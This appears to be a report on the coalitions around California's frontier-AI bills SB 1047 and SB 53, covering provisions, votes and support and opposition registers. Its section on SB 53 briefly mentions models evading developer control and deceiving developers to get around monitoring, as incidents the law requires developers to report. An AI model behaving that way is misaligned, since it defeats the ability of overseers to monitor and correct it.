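# Labor, Civil-Society and AI Safety Coalitions around California's SB 1047 and SB 53

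## The two bills and the groups that disputed them

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, for instance from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or carries out a large cyberattack with no person in charge of it. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53, which is much narrower, on 29 September 2025.

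The bills had an unusual set of backers. Organizations that work on catastrophic risk led the campaigns with a progressive economic group and a youth group, and several unions, women's groups and children's groups joined them. Others who worry about AI, including some researchers and digital-rights groups, objected or stayed out. They disagreed with the backers partly over whether work on possible future disasters helps or hurts the people AI is already harming.

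### How a bill moves through Sacramento

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it. A bill often also has a sponsor, an outside organization that helps draft it and leads the campaign for it. Elsewhere in the United States, "sponsor" usually means the legislator, and national bill trackers use the word that way. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two Democrats as the sponsors of SB 53, although its sponsors in the Californian sense were three advocacy groups.

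SB 53 entered the Senate on 7 January 2025. Two policy committees, which debate a bill's merits, each approved it 13 to 0, in March and April. The Appropriations Committee, which looks at cost, put it on the "suspense file", a holding list for bills that would cost the state money, and released it with amendments on 23 May. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. The Assembly, the lower house, considered the bill in its own committees over the summer and passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. It accepted them 29 to 8 on 13 September. The bill then went to the governor, who can sign or veto it. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto.

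When a bill is in committee, staff write an analysis that lists the organizations for and against it. Organizations that register as "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended" name the changes they want, so they are bargaining as much as judging the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the last committee analysis of that bill, lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill was amended.

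Such bargaining can change an organization's listed position. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, recounts how the AI company Anthropic suggested amendments to SB 1047 and announced measured support after some were adopted. Registers also go out of date. In September 2025, staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53 because the latest amendments had been printed only the week before. Each entry is therefore best read as a position on one version of a bill.

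### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, described the targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters could take that as a reason to worry less about the burden on industry, while critics could take it as proof that the bill was speculative.

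The bill's central requirement was that developers take reasonable care that their models would not cause or enable a "critical harm". The June draft listed these harms: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it; and other harms of comparable severity.

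According to the official digest of the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol and build the capability to shut the model down fully before training began. The developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. From 1 January 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, report safety incidents to that office and give it access to the unredacted protocol and audit reports. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill protected employees, including contractors' staff, from retaliation for reporting violations or dangers to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

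The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing for damages and court orders and, in limited circumstances such as actual harm to people or property, for civil penalties. Kohler notes that the Attorney General had to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A careless protocol could thus count against a company in court. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, which would go ahead only if the legislature funded it.

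The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, and Wiener amended it heavily in mid-August. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the roll call in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Some accounts give 49 to 15, but the journal prints later vote changes for several other bills that day and none for SB 1047, so 48 to 16 is the official figure. Thirteen of the 77 members who had answered the morning's roll cast no vote on the bill. The Senate then accepted the amendments by 30 to 9.

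Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. His stated objection was to the criteria that triggered its rules. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, quotes the veto message, in which he wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions". On that view, a small model that screens patients or job applicants deserves more scrutiny than a huge one that answers trivia questions. Defenders of the bill can reply that the harms it named come from a model's capabilities, wherever it is deployed, and that training compute is a rough but workable sign of capability.

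Two senior Californian Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, welcomed the veto. Wiener said in a statement on the California Senate website that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He complained that the governor had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had raised none of these criticisms while the text could still be changed. An override was never likely because it takes 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six more than the bill had won.

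### The working group and SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom promised to work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics on rules with a firmer empirical basis, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024). He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Li had been among the best-known opponents of SB 1047, which she said would "stifle innovation".

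The group published its final report in June 2025. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), its recommendations covered how to base policy on evidence, how to weigh transparency against security, and how much to regulate a fast-changing field. The three leaders summarized the approach as "trust but verify". Wiener had introduced SB 53 five months before the report. He amended it in July, and by September committee staff described it as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

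SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It applies to developers who train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them, reduces the risk, uses outside evaluators, secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, and decides whether to deploy. The law sets no particular standard for these practices, but the company must follow its published framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

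Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

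SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than SB 1047 defined critical harm. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; it commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. These three ways do not include discrimination, surveillance or job loss, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

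Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control must be reported only if they have caused death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can require a report before anyone is harmed, provided the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing catastrophic risks, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. CalCompute also returns, with a 14-member planning consortium that includes three representatives of labor organizations.

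| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Central duty | Reasonable care against critical harm, with a written safety protocol | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Requires a transparency report |
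| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees of developers and of their contractors | Developers' employees who work on critical safety risks |
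| Enforcement | Suits by the Attorney General for damages, court orders and, in limited cases, penalties | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, through the Attorney General |
| CalCompute | Planned, subject to funding | Planned, subject to funding |

Newsom objected in his veto message to rules that depend on a model's size and ignore its use. That objection looks odd beside SB 53, which still depends on size but imposes lighter duties. A company could have broken the law under SB 1047 by releasing a model that was too dangerous, whereas under SB 53 it does so by failing to publish or report required information, misleading the public or departing from its own framework.

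### The sponsors

SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. Encode Justice is a youth organization that Sneha Revanur founded as a high-school student in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores.

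The economic group and the youth group also sponsored SB 53, while the Secure AI Project, a newer nonprofit that works on law to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Each bill therefore had one sponsor that worked mainly on catastrophic risk and two that came to the issue from other work. This suggests that the bills were not purely a project of the AI safety movement, though sponsorship alone does not show who did most of the drafting or paid for the campaign.

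### Present harms, catastrophic risk and the quarrel between them

Present-harm advocates are people and groups who work mainly on what AI already does to people: discrimination, surveillance, job loss, deepfakes and harm to children. Safety groups work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The labels describe emphasis, and many organizations fit both or neither. Encode Justice began by working on biased algorithms and later sponsored two catastrophic-risk bills. A union that bargains over scheduling software and also signs a letter on frontier models strictly fits neither label, because its main work is representing its members.

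Critics who make the distraction argument say that concern about catastrophic risk draws attention, money and law away from present harms. They reason that legislators can hold only so many hearings a year, foundations can make only so many grants, and talk of human extinction gets more press than a faulty hiring tool. They often add that people who have suffered discrimination or appeared in a deepfake can testify to it, whereas the catastrophes are forecasts. Lofgren pressed this second point against SB 1047. Kohler quotes her objection that the bill addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks", among which she counted misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement as demonstrable. Someone could accept that the catastrophic risks are real and still think they crowd out more urgent work, or could think the science too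 weak for legislation even if the bill took nothing away from advocates working on present harms. Lofgren also called the science of AI safety underdeveloped and wanted the federal government to handle the issue.

The "address both" reply is that the two kinds of harm can be tackled together and need not compete. In Wiener's simple version, SB 1047 dealt with catastrophe, and other bills dealt with many of the harms on Lofgren's list. That session's record gives his argument some support. On the afternoon it passed SB 1047, the Assembly also passed, without a no vote, SB 926 on sexually explicit deepfakes and SB 942 on disclosure of AI-generated content. Newsom said he had approved 17 laws on generative AI in the 30 days around the veto. So the fight over SB 1047 did not use up the legislature's capacity for AI bills. But Bustamante describes the other laws as mainly about deepfakes and digital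 likeness, which leaves out the harder problems of discrimination and lost jobs, and nobody can know what advocates might have won had SB 1047 never existed. A more ambitious form of the reply is that the two causes share opponents and remedies, because the same few companies build the models and the same tools, such as disclosure and whistleblower protection, serve both. Committee staff opened their June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with an open letter that similarly grouped the risks together, in which current and former employees of AI companies listed entrenched inequality, manipulation and loss of control.

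The two California campaigns made people act on views that are easy to hold in an essay. To appear in a register, an organization has to take a position on a particular bill, by a deadline, in front of legislators whose votes it may need for something else. The same legislature was also considering bills on workplace software, deepfakes and children's safety, so we can check which groups supported each other's bills. If the distraction argument is right, present-harm advocates should mostly have opposed or avoided the frontier bills, and those who joined should have gained little. If the "address both" reply is right, safety groups should have supported labor and civil-rights bills, just as unions supported theirs. The veto of SB 1047 makes the test stronger, because any partner who regretted the first campaign had a full year to leave before Newsom signed SB 53.

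## Who registered support and opposition

Committee staff printed registers of support and opposition for both bills, and four of them are similar enough to compare. The first is in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dated 2 April 2024. The other three are in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dated 18 June 2024, and its two analyses titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 16 July and 11 September. Over those 17 months, the number of supporting entries rose from 41 to 56, but the makeup of the list changed far more than its length.

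| Entries | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | 14 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Companies and investors | 21 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Labor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Civil rights, privacy and tech accountability | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Children's, youth and women's groups | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **All support** | **41** | **39** | **40** | **56** |
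| Support if amended | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oppose (trade associations and businesses) | 9 | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| Oppose unless amended (trade associations) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The totals come from the committees. The table groups organizations by their main work, so a union counts as labor regardless of its views on extinction risk from AI. The safety row includes research organizations, university centers and student societies that focus on advanced AI. The company row covers firms of every kind, including several that do not build AI, and the placement of a few obscure names there (Denizen, Momentum, Paper Farms) is a guess. The "Other" row contains economic and political campaigners, such as Economic Security California Action and the progressive network Indivisible, along with universities and organizations that fit nowhere else, such as AI for Animals.

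Someone else sorting the same names would probably classify three or four of them differently. The most important choice is where to put Encode Justice, the youth group that sponsored both bills. It appears three times on each SB 53 register, as Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice, and all three entries are in the youth row. If its work is now considered mainly about catastrophic risk, they would move to the safety row, and the September 2025 counts would be 18 safety entries and 12 from children's, youth and women's groups. Counting Encode once, the July list has 38 organizations and the September list has 54.

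### SB 1047 in April and June 2024

In April 2024, 35 of the 41 registered supporters were safety groups or businesses. The safety groups ranged from the Future of Life Institute, which had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, to student societies at Harvard and MIT. Most of the businesses were small. They included Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching scientific papers, two venture funds and a marketing agency. None of the large developers Wiener had aimed the bill at was listed as supporting or opposing it.

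The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote in their summary that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill. This was accurate for the tech companies, but the only labor body registered in support was the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity.

By June the list had gained three names and lost five. The most important addition was SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, whose members include care workers, janitors and public employees. The Latino Community Foundation, a grant-maker, and Chapman University also joined. Two digital-rights groups appeared for the first time, both as "support if amended": the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit, and Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that campaigns against surveillance.

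The five organizations missing from the June list were the Iron Workers, the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and the AI startup Imbue. At least three of them later reappeared as supporters. The sponsors counted the Iron Workers and Imbue among SB 1047's supporters at the veto, and the Iron Workers and the Future of Life Institute registered support for SB 53. The April list comes from a Senate committee and the June list from an Assembly committee, so the missing organizations may have written to the first committee and not the second, rather than withdrawn their support.

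In June 2024, SB 1047 looked on paper like a project of the AI safety movement and some sympathetic startups, with the support of one big union. Anyone making the distraction argument could have cited the register as evidence, because hardly any organization on it worked mainly on discrimination, surveillance, job loss or harm to children, and the two privacy groups that came closest had attached conditions.

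### Late support and opposition outside the registers

The coalition had grown by the end of September. On the day of the veto, the three sponsors published their own list of the bill's supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They listed SEIU, the Iron Workers and three other union bodies that are on neither the April nor the June register. Those three are the California Federation of Labor Unions, the statewide umbrella body; the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery workers among others; and SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers. The sponsors also listed the National Organization for Women and Parents Together, a parents' advocacy group.

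The Verge Today reported, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, that SAG-AFTRA had supported the bill in a letter. More than 180 artists, most from Hollywood, also backed it. Some of the bill's best-known supporters therefore joined the campaign late and appealed to the governor more than to the legislative committees.

The sponsors' list calls for more caution than a register because it is a campaign document, and the sponsors had an interest in making the coalition look as large as possible. They gave no dates and mostly did not specify what form an organization's support took. They also counted the California legislature and 77 percent of the state's voters as part of the coalition, which is a loose use of the word, since the voter figure comes from polling. Still, their claims are reasonably consistent with other evidence where a comparison is possible. SEIU, the Iron Workers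 and the Latino Community Foundation are all on at least one register for SB 1047. The sponsors claimed only that Anthropic thought the bill good on balance, which is about what the company had said.

Three companies opposed the bill in letters but are not on the April or June register. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) describes letters to lawmakers from Meta, which argued that the bill would deter innovation, and from Google, which predicted that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, signed another letter with more than 130 founders.

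Google and other AI companies missing from the register may have seen no need to register because trade associations were already making the case. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies pointed out in a *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August, that many of their members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety. The signatories were leading AI developers, so a register that lists the Chamber but not Google can understate AI companies' involvement.

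### SB 53 in July and September 2025

The SB 53 register of July 2025 has 40 supporting entries, one more than the SB 1047 register of June 2024, but the two lists have little in common. Company and investor entries fell from 20 to 6, as most of the startups and small funds that had made up half of the first list were absent from the second. Groups that had worked on harms technology already causes took their place. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted amendments to SB 1047, supported SB 53 without conditions. TechEquity Action, which campaigns on the tech industry's effects on workers and housing, registered support, as did Tech Oversight California and The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers. Common Sense Media, best known for rating films and apps for parents, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego also registered support.

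The Iron Workers and SEIU California were the two labor organizations that registered support. The University of California also registered support, and it had an interest in the bill, which names it as the preferred home for CalCompute.

Sixteen more entries had joined by 11 September, and none had left. Half of the newcomers were children's, youth or women's groups:

- Design It for Us
- Mothers Against Media Addiction
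- NoSo November
- Parents Television and Media Council
- Parents Together Action
- Rights4Girls
- Young People's Alliance
- Youth Power Project

Several of these were already known for campaigning about social media or television. Another three, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Public Interest Privacy Center and Transparency Coalition.ai, work on privacy or on making technology companies more open. The remaining five were the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, the education nonprofit InnovateEDU and the company Scorecard.

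Anthropic is the only frontier developer on any of the four registers. In a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, the company welcomed SB 53's reliance on disclosure and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. An organization could therefore support SB 53 partly because it differed from SB 1047, which is one reason to be careful about treating the two bills' supporters as a single coalition that grew.

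Safety groups and businesses supplied 85 percent of the supporting entries for SB 1047 in both April and June 2024. Their share of the entries for SB 53 was 41 percent in September 2025, when children's, youth and women's groups had as many entries as safety groups. Labor still had only three of the 56 entries. This count understates labor's weight, because one of the three is a federation that represents unions across the state but counts the same as a single business or university laboratory. Still, the growth in supporting entries between the two bills came mainly from children's and youth groups and tech-accountability groups, and much less from unions.

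Late support for SB 1047 is better evidence of commitment than late support for SB 53, even though less of it appears in the committee records. The unions and women's groups that came out for SB 1047 in 2024 did so while much of the AI industry and several leading Democrats were trying to stop it. Supporting SB 53 was fairly low-risk by the time the 16 newcomers signed up. The Senate had already passed it with no votes against, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had fought SB 1047 to the end, was asking for changes without opposing the new bill.

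### Who stayed and who appeared once

The table tracks some of the organizations most relevant to whether the two camps can work together. The middle column gives the sponsors' list at the time of the veto, which they described as partial, so a dash there is only weak evidence of an organization's position.

| Organization | April 2024 | June 2024 | Sponsors' list, September 2024 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
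|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | Support | – | – | – | Support |
| Iron Workers | Support | – | Named | Support | Support |
| SEIU | – | Support | Named | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | – | – | Named | – | Support |
| SAG-AFTRA | – | – | Named | – | – |
| UFCW | – | – | Named | – | – |
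| National Organization for Women | – | – | Named | – | – |
| Parents Together | – | – | Named | – | Support |
| Latino Community Foundation | – | Support | Named | – | – |
| Oakland Privacy | – | Support if amended | – | Support | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | – | Support if amended | – | – | – |
| Common Sense Media | – | – | – | Support | Support |
| TechEquity Action | – | – | – | Support | Support |
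| Anthropic | – | – | "Good on balance" | – | Support |

The Iron Workers and SEIU were the steadiest labor supporters. Each backed both bills and was on the SB 53 support list by July 2025. The California Federation of Labor Unions also backed both bills, but late each time. SAG-AFTRA and UFCW appear only in connection with SB 1047.

The April and June 2024 registers list a total of 44 organizations supporting SB 1047. Only 12 of them are on the September 2025 register for SB 53, or 13 if Secure AI Future is the former Safe AI Future. Businesses account for most of the loss, since only three of the 21 on the April 2024 list remained. Safety groups also changed, with 14 entries in April 2024 and 15 in September 2025, but no more than five organizations in both. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, is not on either SB 53 register.

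About three-quarters of the organizations backing SB 53 had not been on the committee registers for SB 1047. A few of those, including Parents Together and the labor federation, had supported SB 1047 in other ways. Others, such as Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action, seem to have joined only for SB 53. The alliance of September 2025 was therefore mostly new, built around a small core of SEIU, the Iron Workers, a handful of safety groups and the two returning sponsors.

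Among the larger unions that were partners in 2024, three returned and two are not on the list. A return by nearly all of the 2024 partners would have been good evidence that they valued the first campaign. The stronger evidence for the "address both" reply is that so many groups with no earlier tie to the bills joined when they could see what the first campaign had achieved and whom it had involved.

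### The opposing side

In April 2024, the registered opponents of SB 1047 were nine trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. By June there were 19 registered opponents, and two more groups opposed the bill unless amended. The new opponents included associations for fuel retailers, land title companies and suppliers of roadside barriers, none of which was likely to train a frontier model. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition, and many of these groups were probably listed more because they joined its letter than because they had studied the bill themselves.

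Fewer organizations opposed SB 53 than SB 1047. In July 2025, two opposed SB 53 outright and four opposed it unless amended. By September, five opposed it outright and four opposed it unless amended. The September analysis names only five of these nine in its opening summary, leaving out the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Insights Association. All nine were among the 21 organizations that opposed SB 1047 in June 2024, assuming the Business Software Association is the group listed then as BSA. The other 12 had dropped out. Wiener's supporters, by contrast, were mostly different from the year before.

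The California Chamber of Commerce criticized SB 53 less harshly than SB 1047. In its August 2024 alert, it called SB 1047 "fundamentally flawed" and said amendments could not fix it. In July 2025, the Chamber and its partners wrote that they expected amendments could resolve their concerns about SB 53, and they thanked Wiener for focusing on transparency. They kept the same formal position in September, although Wiener had by then removed two provisions they had objected to in July: whistleblower protection for contractors, and the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered.

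None of the four registers lists a union or a children's, women's, civil-rights or digital-rights group as an opponent. This lack of open opposition from present-harm advocates counts against the distraction argument. However, the registers show little about how many of these advocates avoided the bills, because organizations that stayed out are not listed.

### What the registers leave out

SAG-AFTRA, the EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) are all missing from the September 2025 register, and the ACLU is missing from the other three too. An organization may be absent because it was neutral, was divided, had no staff to spare, or made its views known some other way, so these absences don't establish what the three organizations thought of SB 53. SAG-AFTRA and UFCW are affiliates of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, whose California body is on the September list, and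 they may have let it represent them.

The register missed some positions. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* names OpenAI among the opponents of SB 53 and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, among its supporters. Neither is on the September list. The lists also omit individuals, and with them much of the public argument over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, publicly endorsed that bill in August 2024. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and eight California Democrats in Congress opposed it.

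The register also doesn't measure effort. In June 2024, it gave a separate line to each signatory of a joint letter from The Future Society and a group of laboratories and startups. A union that sends its lobbyist to every hearing also gets one line. The sponsors of SB 1047 reported that more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September 2024 and that over 7,000 signed a petition organized by Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Those figures come from interested parties, but they describe activity that a list of names doesn't show.

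The labels "support" and "opposition" also don't show what organizations thought of individual provisions. In April 2024, the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 while commending its plan for CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but warned that private donations to CalCompute could give large technology companies influence over it.

The registers are also hard to interpret because the bills kept changing. Staff printed the June 2024 register alongside amendments that the committee had not yet adopted, so the organizations on it had written about an earlier draft. The problem is greater in the September 2025 register, where late amendments prompted the staff's warning about outdated positions. Those amendments removed the independent audits that were to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A parents' group or union that sent its letter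 in August was supporting a stronger bill than the one it is listed under, and the register doesn't show whether it objected to the change.

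## Why unions, women's groups and children's groups backed the bills

Supporters gave their reasons in letters to Newsom, hearing testimony and interviews; the committee registers list only who supported the bills. Four reasons recur: the risk of catastrophe, the greater harm it would do to vulnerable groups, the wish to hold technology companies to account, and the experience of social media growing for years without rules. Most supporters who explained their position gave more than one reason, usually the danger named in the bill and a concern closer to their own work.

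### The reasons they gave

The 2024 letters often mention catastrophe, although most of these groups work on other issues. For the Verge article *One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill*, Lovely (2024) obtained letters to Newsom from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California. SAG-AFTRA said SB 1047 would make developers test for and guard against disasters such as bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. NOW said that expert warnings had moved it to act. Fund Her warned of a race to build the first "independent thinking AI", after which guardrails would come too late, a concern close to safety groups' warnings about losing control of AI.

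More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainers made a similar argument in an open letter on 24 September 2024. *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes their claim that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore".

The women's groups and the entertainers relied on experts for their view of the danger. The entertainers cited a statement that Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) attributed to around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) had called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. It is reasonable for a group without its own laboratory to rely on experts, but the experts disagreed,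 and Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, told Lovely that she trusted the experts who had warned of the danger because they cared more about the public's wellbeing than Big Tech executives did, so her belief in the catastrophe rested partly on distrust of the companies.

NOW put the most emphasis on the unequal burden. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote to Newsom that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women", and Fund Her raised the same concern. The claim is easier to accept for sexual deepfakes, which NOW had already campaigned to ban, than for a bioweapon or a power grid failure. Such disasters tend to hurt poor and sick people most, but in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, her statement after the veto, Nunes did not explain why women in particular would suffer more. She also wrote that unregulated AI would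 "continue to have devastating consequences", which suggests that she had present harms in mind at least as much as future ones.

That statement is mostly about holding companies to account. Nunes defended putting Big Tech "on the legal hook" for the harm it causes and mentioned neither weapons nor cyberattacks. She had already told Lovely that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Because the bill placed enforceable duties on the biggest developers, someone who gave no thought to bioweapons could support it on this ground. The voice actors' association NAVA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, came close to this position. In Nava Voices (2024), a joint letter of 19 September, they asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with a bill on disclosing training data. They began by citing a fake campaign ad that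 imitated Kamala Harris's voice, argued for transparency and accountability, and did not mention catastrophe.

The parents' groups relied more on the example of social media. In a letter to Newsom, ParentsTogether Action (2024) complained that families were "always playing catch up" with new threats, from social media to gun violence, and said that SB 1047 offered a rare chance to act early. McGinty and Nunes also made the comparison with social media, as Wiener had at a hearing on 18 June 2024. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked him what harm waiting would do, he answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and were now dealing with the results.

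By 2025, the comparison with social media had become the main argument. Twenty-three organizations signed Encode (2025), a letter to Newsom supporting SB 53. Most of them work with children, young people or parents, and none is a union. The signatories, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, wrote that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and that the same companies were now leading the race in AI. They referred to catastrophic risk only when explaining what the bill required, and gave no example of a catastrophe.

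Their comparison holds only in part. Google and Meta both run large social platforms and build frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic started as AI companies. The signatories also claimed that rules like SB 53's would have let Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, two former Facebook employees, speak out about the company's harms years earlier. An exact equivalent of SB 53 probably would not have done so. Its whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on catastrophic risks, and slow damage to teenagers' mental health does not qualify because the law counts only single large incidents. The comparison still supports a broader lesson, that the public should learn what companies know before the damage is obvious, and SB 53 applies it to different harms.

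### Supporters who gave no public reason

The motives of some of the largest organizations are the least documented. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June hearing, helps little because the committee gave two witnesses on each side two minutes each and asked everyone else for only a name, an affiliation and a position. Kimberly Rosenberger of SEIU, the service employees' union, arrived while opponents were lining up at the microphone and explained that she was trying to be in two places at once. She said she was in support but did not say why.

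There seems to be no public letter explaining why the California Federation of Labor Unions or the Latino Community Foundation supported SB 1047. Later remarks offer a hint about the Federation's reasons. *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence* quotes its president, Lorena Gonzalez, speaking in 2026 of "Big Tech billionaires that are trying to buy our government". The same year, the AFL-CIO described the Federation's agenda for protecting workers as "AI safety measures". So when a union supports AI safety, it may mean protecting workers from surveillance and replacement. But these remarks came well over a year after the veto, and the speakers were not explaining their position on SB 1047.

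The table lists the reasons on record, including those of Economic Security California Action, one of the bills' sponsors. The entries for NOW and Fund Her include what their leaders told Lovely, and NOW's entry also includes its statement after the veto. A dash means no such reason is on record.

| Supporter | The catastrophe | Unequal burden | Holding companies to account | Lesson of social media | Other reasons |
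|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Yes | – | – | – | Deepfakes and stolen likenesses |
| NOW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | California as a model for the world |
| Fund Her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| ParentsTogether Action | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Public infrastructure for AI research |
| Entertainers' letter | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| NAVA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy | – | – | Yes | – | Deepfakes; falling public trust in AI |
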